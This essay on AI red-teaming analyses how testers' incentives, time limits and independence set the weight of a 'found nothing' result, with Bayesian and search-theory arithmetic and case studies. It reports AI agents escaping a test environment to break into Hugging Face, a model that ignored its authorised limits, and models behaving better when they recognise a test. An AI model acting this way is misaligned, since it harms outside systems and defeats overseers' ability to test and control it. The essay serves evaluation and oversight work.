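# How the incentives and independence of AI red teamers affect whether a finding of nothing can be believed

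## What a finding of nothing claims, and what decides its weight

AI red teaming is a search for inputs or conditions under which an AI system behaves dangerously. A red team may try to get a chatbot to help with a weapon, or check whether a software agent enters a computer without permission. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test questions, a red team can adapt what it tries to the system it is testing.

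A model's developer usually also decides whether to release it. Developers often publish test results with a new model in a document called a system card. Some now promise outside testing as well. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge on 29 September 2026 to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

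Some red-team tests end in a null result, in which the team reports that it searched one version of a model for a dangerous behaviour, using certain methods for a certain time, and did not find it. How strongly this suggests that the model lacks the behaviour depends on how hard the team looked and whether it would have reported the behaviour if it had found it. The team's employer, pay and deadlines affect both.

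A finding of nothing also differs from an inconclusive result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. Without that option, a team that lacked the access it needed may report that it found no dangerous behaviour, just as a team that searched well would.

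### Who does the searching

In-house testers are employees of the developer, which pays them and decides what to publish. Bounty hunters take part in bug bounty programmes, in which a developer or sponsor pays only those who find and report a specified flaw. The programme's terms determine whether they may publish. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and government that test models or review the developer's safety claims. They are funded by developers, donors or other clients, and what they may publish depends on their access agreement with the developer. NPR found that some post their full reports on their own websites. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside the developer, with access to staff and internal systems.

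Government testers are public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund them, and they decide what to publish within secrecy rules and their agreements with developers.

A tester is independent when its pay, career and future access do not depend on what the test finds. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a wider standard, under which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It also requires the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. An evaluator with no financial stake can still fall short of this standard if the developer controls the scope (the questions, models,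 dates and materials the tester may examine) or holds a redaction right (a contractual power to remove information from the tester's report).

### The arithmetic of a null

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the dangerous behaviour is present. Let the search power, s, be the probability that the search finds the behaviour if it is present. Let the reporting probability, r, be the probability that a discovery of the behaviour reaches the outsider. We assume for now that the team raises no false alarms.

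If the danger is present, the outsider can still receive a null in two ways. The search may miss the behaviour, with probability 1 − s. Or the search may find it and the finding may fail to get through, with probability s(1 − r). These add up to 1 − sr. If the danger is absent, a null is certain. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of danger after a null:

posterior = p(1 − sr) / (p(1 − sr) + 1 − p)

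A finding of nothing multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − sr. The results below assume a prior of 30%.

| Search power s | Reporting probability r | Probability of danger after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% |

A strong search by a team that would report only half of its findings is worth about as much as a weak search by a team that would report all of them. Even a perfect search by the first team would still leave an 18% probability of danger. However good the search, the odds of danger cannot fall below 1 − r times their prior value. More effort also makes less difference when reporting is doubtful. Raising s from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the posterior probability from 20% to 4% if every finding is reported, but only from 26% to 19% if half are.

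The probability that a finding is reported, r, can fall to about one half without anyone conspiring to hide it. The tester must recognise the finding as serious, a manager or client must let it stand, and the published text must still convey it. If 80% of findings pass each step, r is about 0.51. For a finding of nothing to lower an outsider's probability of a serious problem from 30% to below 5%, sr must be at least 0.88, where s is the probability that testers find the problem if it exists. If s and r are equal, each must be around 0.94.

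The formula assumes that a suppressed finding becomes a clean report, but sometimes it leads to no report at all. A tester who refuses to sign a false null but isn't allowed to publish a true finding will publish nothing. A published null from such a tester carries as much weight as it would if r were 1, and a missing report becomes a warning. But an outsider can recognize that warning only if he knows a test took place. If nobody announces tests in advance, he can't tell a withheld report from a test that never happened.

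The prior matters too, and for some dangers it is high. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms can consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, such as help with planning crimes. If the prior probability that some input gets past a model's safeguards is 95%, a null from a search with s = 0.9 and perfect reporting still leaves a 66% probability that such an input exists. After such a null, it is usually more likely that the team missed something than that there was nothing to find. The prior may be far lower for a narrower and rarer danger, so a null means little until the report states exactly which behaviour the team looked for.

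False alarms also weaken a null. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security vendor's research lab, derives the effect. If a procedure also raises the alarm on acceptable models with probability f, the multiplier on the odds under full reporting becomes (1 − s)/(1 − f). With s = 0.9, a null lowers the 30% prior to about 5% if f = 0.1, but only to about 22% if f = 0.85. When a team "breaks" nearly every model it tests, safe or not, its failure to break one is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe. The attack success rate that red teams like to quote is not enough to determine how much weight their nulls deserve.

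### Hours of search, and flaws that no number of hours will reach

Search power grows with effort. The simplest model supposes that each hour of search has the same small chance of hitting the flaw, at a rate λ per hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance of having missed it then shrinks by a constant proportion each hour, and after t hours

s = 1 − exp(−λt)

At an average of one hit every twenty hours (0.05 per hour), a team reaches a search power of s = 0.4 after about ten hours and s = 0.9 after 46. These are the values in the table, so cutting the test from 46 hours to ten raises the posterior from 4% to 20%, even if the team hides nothing.

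Real test windows are sometimes that short. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, and that it received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. If twenty days would give a search power of 0.9, four days would give 0.37 on the exponential curve. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has published λ for such a test and SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time.

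The same curve describes a benchmark, with prompts in place of hours. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, Kaur calculates that it still has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public set), so s is about 0.41. At one in ten thousand, the chance of a clean run is 95%. At one in a hundred, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. The same null result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but very little evidence about rare ones. If the 520 prompts represent the use in question, a clean run shows with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%.

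Even these figures overstate how thorough a search is, since they assume that each try is independent. Benchmark authors write many prompts as variants of one another. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the effective size of the test is about 29% of its nominal size. Kaur applies a stricter rule to human experts, counting a hundred messages as one trial if each is shaped by the reply to the last. A red team that reports thousands of attempts may therefore have searched much less than the number suggests.

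The deeper problem with the exponential curve is that s approaches 1 as t grows. Search theory developed around problems where this is a reasonable assumption. It began in the US Navy's anti-submarine research group in the Second World War, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) still proves, for the optimal search plan it studies, that the probability of detection converges to one as search time goes to infinity. Searchers will eventually find a submarine that their sonar can detect, but a red-teaming method cannot detect some flaws in a model, however long testers use it.

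The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, is a well-documented case of this. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later had to decide how much weight to give that silence. The sensors had an estimated detection probability of at least 0.9 within 1,730 metres. The analysts capped all such estimates at 0.9, because past searches had shown that manufacturers' and operators' figures were optimistic. Allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed the beacons reduced the detection probability to 0.77. They then used the formula above to lower the probability that the wreckage lay in the areas the ships had covered.

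The wreck was lying in one of those areas. When investigators recovered a beacon and connected it to a full battery, it gave no signal. Both beacons had probably been dead since the crash, so listening for longer would probably not have helped. The team had doubted the beacons and drawn a second map on the assumption that both had failed, and this map gave the true location a high probability. Searchers using sonar found the wreck in April 2011, after one week. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, concluded that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed that the covered area could not contain it.

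The analysts themselves concluded that they should have kept both possibilities in one calculation. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) repeats that, after the failed search, a joint estimate would have covered both beacons that were not working and working beacons that went undetected. The same can be done for a red team. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flaw, if present, is out of the method's reach, and a 90% chance that the search finds a flaw within reach. The search then has a 72% chance of finding a flaw that is present, and an honestly reported finding of nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to 11%. If a flaw is present after all, the chance that it is out of reach has risen from 20% to 71%. Unlimited further hours with the same method would lower the probability of a flaw only to 8%, so the next hour is better used on a different method.

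Outside testers of AI have good reason to expect such flaws. They often get only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not examine the model's internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access would reduce the number of dangers that go undetected. Dangers can also go undetected when a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early account of its work, that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out anything near the most that a motivated user could. Both testing methods and models have advanced since then.

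### What an outsider has to go on

A reader of a null result usually sees neither s nor r. One way to measure search power is with a planted flaw, a known fault secretly put into a system to count how often searchers find it. A back-check, a second and independent test of a sample of cases, can catch a false or careless first report. Published results seldom include such checks. Developers routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, which could be used to measure search power, but according to Kaur almost none report how often their procedure detects it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

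So the outsider has to estimate s and r from what is visible, and much of that concerns incentives, such as who employs the testers, when the release is due, and who can veto the report. These incentives matter even without fraud, because searching takes time and effort, and people stop when another hour no longer seems worth it.

The reward for finding a flaw can determine how much weight a null deserves. Suppose a searcher gains B, in money or standing, from a finding, and each further hour costs him c. He starts with the same prior as the outsider. Once his probability that the flaw exists has dropped to q, the expected gain from another hour is about λqB. He continues while this exceeds c and stops when q = c/(λB). If λ is 0.05 and an hour costs $100, he searches for 27 hours for a reward of $20,000, and the probability that the flaw exists is still 10% when he stops. For $50,000 he searches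 for almost 47 hours, and the probability falls to 4%. For less than about $6,700 he does not start. If a finding would hurt him, because it delays a launch or annoys a client, B is negative and he searches only as long as someone makes him.

Nobody behaves exactly like this. Professional pride and fear of a later scandal also belong in B, and may make up most of it for many testers. Still, practitioners do describe the pressure. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-team practice, found that organisations often treat red teaming as "the last pass", a check after development is finished, when any finding means costly rework. One interviewee described a test of weather-prediction software in which the team reached core functions and the organisation angrily ordered it to stop. Such an order lowers s. Pressure can also affect r without anyone censoring researchers. Adan and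 colleagues take up Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their future access.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessment, and that red teaming may sometimes be more performance than risk reduction. Red teaming done for show has an s near zero, but its finding of nothing would look much like any other.

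An outsider who cannot tell a serious test from a performance can average over the two possibilities when he has a single null to interpret. If he thinks the team is equally likely to be diligent and candid (sr = 0.9) or cursory or muzzled (sr = 0.1), he uses sr = 0.5, and a null lowers his probability of a flaw from 30% to 18%. The Air France analysts did much the same. Aircraft and ships had searched the surface for almost six days without seeing any debris. The analysts thought a working search was so unlikely to find nothing that they assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons.

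When testers all depend on one developer's goodwill, several reports of finding nothing are much weaker evidence of safety than their number suggests. Suppose five teams each report finding nothing. If each team was diligent or cursory independently of the others, the probability of danger drops to about 1%. If all five work under the same pressure, so that they are either all diligent or all cursory, it drops only to 11%.

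### Severe tests and absent evidence

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about scientific evidence in general. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, sets a minimum requirement. A conjecture has not passed a severe test if people retain it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. Mayo (2025), a journal article with the same opening title, gives the full requirement. Data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have found it false if and only if it is false.

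Suppose the claim is "this model does not have the dangerous behaviour" and the test includes both the search and the reporting. The probability that Mayo asks for is then sr, the chance that the search finds the behaviour if it is present (s) times the chance that the tester reports it once found (r). With s = 0.9 and r = 0.5, sr is 0.45. A dangerous model would more likely than not have received a clean report, so the claim has not passed a severe test, even if the tester worked hard. Mayo says that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not sufficient, and the severity is zero if a sincere team uses a method that cannot find the flaw.

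Mayo would not accept the posterior in the table as a measure of how well anyone has tested the claim. Severity measures how thoroughly a claim has been probed, whereas a posterior measures how probable it is. An outsider who starts with a 1% prior for the danger is 99% confident that it is absent before anyone has looked, but by Mayo's standard there is not yet any evidence of its absence. This distinction is useful to readers of safety reports, because a developer who is sure that its model is harmless can present that confidence as though it came from the test.

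Her larger objection is to Bayesians who weigh evidence only by how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses, because this approach can ignore the rules an investigator used to select what to test and what to report. That objection mostly does not apply to a red-team report. The outsider's datum is the published report, not the raw record of the test, and the probability that a dangerous model yields a clean report already includes the effect of any selection before publication. A Bayesian and a severe tester would still disagree about p, but both need to know sr.

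Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, assesses the old saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by comparing the probability of seeing nothing if the thing exists with the probability of seeing nothing if it does not. Seeing nothing favours absence whenever it is more probable under absence, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much. Here the ratio is 1 − sr to 1, so the saying, taken strictly, is wrong for any search with some chance of success and some chance of reporting it, and right only when sr is zero. One of Sober's illustrations, from the physicist Arthur Eddington, is a fishing net that cannot hold fish shorter than ten inches. A catch without small fish is no evidence about whether the lake has any, since the net would have brought up the same catch either way.

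*International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", and notes that bugs often escape red teams with limited access or resources. That is sound advice for a reader who knows nothing about the search. But a finding of nothing can be strong evidence when the search is known to be good. If s and r are both near 0.95, it cuts the odds of danger by a factor of ten.

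### The charge of ad hominem

When someone asks who paid for a clean report, the developer may object that the question is ad hominem because it attacks the author without addressing the result. For some kinds of result, the objection is right. If a tester publishes a failure, the tester's motives stop mattering once someone else reproduces it. Motives don't matter for a mathematical proof either, because everything that bears on its correctness is on the page.

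A null result is closer to testimony, because its weight depends on how good the search was, which the reader did not watch, and on whether any findings were withheld. The tester's motives matter only as evidence about these two things. If someone had measured s, the share of planted flaws the tester finds, and the tester had an unconditional and irrevocable right to publish, the reader would learn little more from the tester's motives and would have little reason to ask about them.

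The objection does apply to people who treat a tester's motive as enough to dismiss a null finding. Knowing that the developer pays the tester doesn't tell us how much to discount the finding, and the discount may be smaller than the one an independent tester's limited access would require. Suppose an employee has months of full access and a search power of s = 0.9, but a bad finding has only a 60% chance of getting out, while an outsider has perfect candour but only the four-day search power of 0.37. The employee's null lowers a 30% prior to 16%, and the outsider's lowers it to 21%. With these numbers, which are invented but not absurd, the employee's null is more informative despite the conflict of interest.

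A tester's motives can also make a finding of nothing more believable. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists political and ideological conflicts of interest alongside financial ones, and describes the former as harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who is convinced that a model is dangerous may raise more false alarms, but also has a strong reason to keep looking. A finding of nothing from that evaluator therefore deserves more weight, just as one from a tester who hoped to find nothing deserves less.

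Cooling-off periods and disclosure of ties are standard for auditors in finance and information security, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies an audit would examine. Some AI testers disclose their interests voluntarily. NPR reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. METR also said that it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and has autonomy over its research methods.

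## Employees who test their own company's model before a release date

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to test a new model, and for some versions they are the only ones. They know far more about the model than outsiders do, but they are not independent, so a finding of nothing from them can be very good or very poor evidence.

### What employees can see

An employee can compare a model with its earlier versions, ask the people who trained it what they changed, and keep testing throughout development. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors some of the access its own researchers use every day. The blogger thezvi quotes the list, which includes saved versions of the model from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

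A developer may withhold some information from outside testers even when it gives them broad access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes a deal under which Anthropic gives METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR but excluded some categories, including the internal designs (architectures) of its models, because it thought the risk of leaks was too high.

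A model's architecture can determine whether a test works. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and testers read these for signs of intentions that the answer does not reveal. OpenAI's researchers used these records to investigate a July 2026 attack in which hundreds of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's safety researchers were warning colleagues about possible new designs that would be harder to understand or control. If a model did more of its reasoning without writing it down, every test that relies on the chain of thought would be less able to find problems. An employee could know about this limitation before the test began, while an outsider might read a harmless-looking record and conclude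 that the model was well behaved.

### What a deadline does to a finding of nothing

Suppose a team testing a model would find a dangerous behaviour about once in every 100 hours of work (λ = 0.01 per hour). On the effort curve, 300 hours of testing give a search power of 95%. If the company moves the release forward and leaves the team 60 hours, search power falls to 45%. With a prior of 30% and full reporting, a null lowers the probability of danger to 2% after 300 hours, but only to 19% after 60 hours. A report that omits the hours could use the same words in both cases.

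The loss is larger if the team needs time to prepare. Suppose the team spends the first 40 hours building tools and learning how the model behaves, with no chance of a discovery. The long test still has a search power of 93%, but the short one has only 18%. If the short test finds nothing, the outsider's probability of danger falls only from 30% to 26%.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o, and that staff were invited to the launch party before testing was complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for work that had previously taken months. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and one person who tested it said some dangerous capabilities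 came to light only two months in. A one-week test would have missed those capabilities if finding them took the same preparation.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. In terms of the effort curve, OpenAI is claiming that λ has risen. That could be true, since software can try many more inputs per hour than a person. But λ would have to be five times as high for 60 hours of testing to reach the original search power of 95%. If automation only doubled λ, search power would be 70% and a null would leave an 11% probability of danger. Automation also probably helps more with some flaws than others. It can repeat a known kind of attack thousands of times, but it can't find a flaw that nobody has thought to test for. A developer could support its claim to be more efficient by showing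 that the faster procedure finds as many known flaws as the slower one did.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that staff under time pressure had used the model itself to fix problems in the software that tested it and to analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. Saving time in this way can weaken a test even if the number of tests stays the same.

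Short schedules can also mean that only employees test the final version. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to verify how well the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. In such cases, an employee's test of the final version may be the best evidence available, so it matters more how many hours the employee had to run it.

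### When finding something would delay the launch

Employees may also have reasons to search less hard, or to say less about what they find, and one of these is equity. In an invented example, an employee holds $2 million in company shares and expects a delayed launch to take 1% off their value. A finding that delayed the launch would cost him $20,000, enough to cancel the reward of the bounty hunter in the earlier example who searched for 27 hours. But an employee who expects to hold his shares for years should want to find a flaw before it causes a scandal. The incentive to search less or stay quiet is strongest for someone who expects to sell before the flaw becomes known.

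Equity can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to retreat from a policy of threatening to claw back stock options from departing employees who did not cooperate with the agreements the company asked them to sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

Managers also decide how much time and protection a test gets. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to the New York Times report in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The workers said OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said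 OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises a need to move faster on security.

Better monitoring might have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later ran new monitoring software on the records of the Hugging Face attack and said the software would have raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This result should be discounted somewhat, because a monitor can more easily catch an incident its designers already know about. Still, the two employees had asked for attention to the right problem before the attack.

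California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts rapid development ahead of safety and that it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped their test environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The second allegation could mean that OpenAI failed to find the signs or that it found them and failed to report them. No court has ruled on the allegations. Pusateri said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published its own technical report and an independent one.

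Pressure also affects who stays on the team. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought there should be a neutral evaluator. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more comfortable and more effective outside. If people like her tend to leave, those who remain may search less suspiciously, even without a manager telling them to. Some departures are not voluntary. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Whatever the reason, her former colleagues could see that an opponent of a release had lost her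 job.

There may also be few people to do the work. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%, are full-time safety staff. Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. The first three companies said the figure was too low but would not supply their own, and Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across all its main teams. A count of safety staff is also a poor guide to how thoroughly a company can search for flaws, since it includes people who never test a model before release.

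### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Internal tests sometimes stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* describes the problem as unreliability and frequent disregard of instructions. Stopping the launch required staff to find the behaviour, managers to accept that it was serious, and the company to give up a planned product.

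This should change what an outsider thinks of OpenAI's testing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, he thinks the team is equally likely to be either diligent and candid (sr = 0.9) or cursory or muzzled (sr = 0.1). If the team reports a real flaw, he should raise his probability that it is diligent and candid from 50% to 90%. If the team next reports finding nothing, a 30% prior probability of a flaw should fall to 7%. Without the earlier report of a flaw, it would have fallen only to 18%.

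That calculation assumes that the next test will take place under the same conditions, which there is reason to doubt. OpenAI cancelled the release two months after the Hugging Face attack, while politicians and the press were watching the company closely. It also had another product to launch, GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, which it released on 29 September at one-fifth of Astra's price. A company with no substitute and less scrutiny might find it harder to cancel. The flaw was also frequent. Almost anyone who uses a model for a while will notice if it often ignores instructions, so finding the problem is weak evidence that the team could detect a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand tasks.

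### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, when they examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

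The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began an investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said that the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, of the leak. Greenblatt denies this. The security staff saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

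Two of the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, 2026). Korbak said that OpenAI gave him this reason orally, without specifying what he had said or when. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.

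Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI rejects the researchers' explanation for the firings. It says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not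 the only reason for the firings, and that the company did not object to Wang's email access in itself. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' parting recommendations, including that it keep its promise to host outside assessors.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and an employer can have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal in detail. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts this but points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for open dialogue whether or not it meant it. The statement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI supports open dialogue.

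How likely the remaining employees are to report a problem depends mainly on what they believe. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Balesni said that some worried about searches of their phones. Both men are parties to the dispute, so their accounts need some caution. But the firings could make people quieter even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who fully accepts the company's version still knows only that three colleagues crossed a line, not exactly where it was, so his safest course is to tell evaluators less.

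Written rules would reduce this problem, and the researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats also wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

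### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The kind of fear that Korbak described has been measured in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives. They had an engineer's access and knowledge and owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them.

In November 2016, during certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results in its 2020 report on the aircraft, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Of the employees who answered, 39% said they felt undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

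The survey measured perceptions, and a worried employee may still report what he finds, but it allows a rough estimate of how much fear could matter. Suppose that 29% of testers would withhold a finding and the rest would always report it, so that r = 0.71. Even with the 95% search power of the 300-hour test, a finding of nothing would then leave a 12% probability of danger instead of 2%. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to this size, or larger if people who did not admit to fear also stayed silent.

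When several employees know about the same finding, a shared manager and deadline can keep them all quiet. If four employees each had a 29% chance of keeping quiet and decided independently, all four would do so less than 1% of the time, but colleagues under the same pressure do not decide independently. The House committee described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and called the result catastrophic. Authorised representatives knew about this test, yet the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

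Boeing later changed how it managed the employees who represent the FAA. An expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in February 2024 that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Managers can therefore still put pressure on employees after a reform that forbids open threats. Testers at AI developers are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives in one respect, because no regulator has delegated them a comparable role that they could invoke against a manager.

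### Whistleblower protection

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks the signatories worried about were not yet regulated. About half of the signatories withheld their names. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members.

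In August 2024, a US senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for records of non-disclosure agreements that might have stopped employees from taking safety concerns to regulators, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. An employee bound by such an agreement could be less likely to report a problem, even years after leaving.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The largest developers must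 also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

The act could help with a null result that an employee knows to be false, because it also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It helps less with a null result that is merely weak. A tester who thinks 60 hours were too few would probably have to show that the company had broken its own published safety framework, or that there was already a specific and substantial danger, which the missing 240 hours were meant to determine.

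In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Unlike California's act, it can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or when the public is in imminent danger. It too covers breaches of the law, not poor testing in general.

Neither law gives much protection to the kind of contact at issue in Korbak's and Balesni's dismissals. California's act does not list outside evaluators such as METR among its recipients, so an employee who tells such an evaluator that a test was too short must rely on their employer's permission.

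## Bounties and open challenges that pay only for a finding

A bounty reverses the incentive that an employee faces before a launch. An employee who finds a flaw may lose money and goodwill. A bounty hunter has no release date to protect and earns nothing for his time unless he finds a flaw, so he wants to find one and report it to the developer.

The weakness of a bounty is that participants don't have to report finding nothing, whereas somebody at least records an employee's null result. When a bounty goes unclaimed, an outsider sees only that nobody has announced a winner, and can't tell whether hundreds of people searched for weeks or nobody thought the prize was worth an evening's work.

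### How long a hunter will search

The hunter in the earlier example could stop as soon as he found the flaw. Suppose instead that he has to commit his hours in advance, perhaps because he must turn down other work. He believes that the flaw exists with probability p, and λ, c and B are again the hit rate, the hourly cost and the reward. If he plans t hours, his expected profit is

pB(1 − exp(−λt)) − ct

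One more hour adds about pλB × exp(−λt) to his expected reward and costs him c. He adds hours until the two are equal, which happens when exp(−λt) = c/(pλB). Search power is 1 − exp(−λt), so

s = 1 − c/(pλB)

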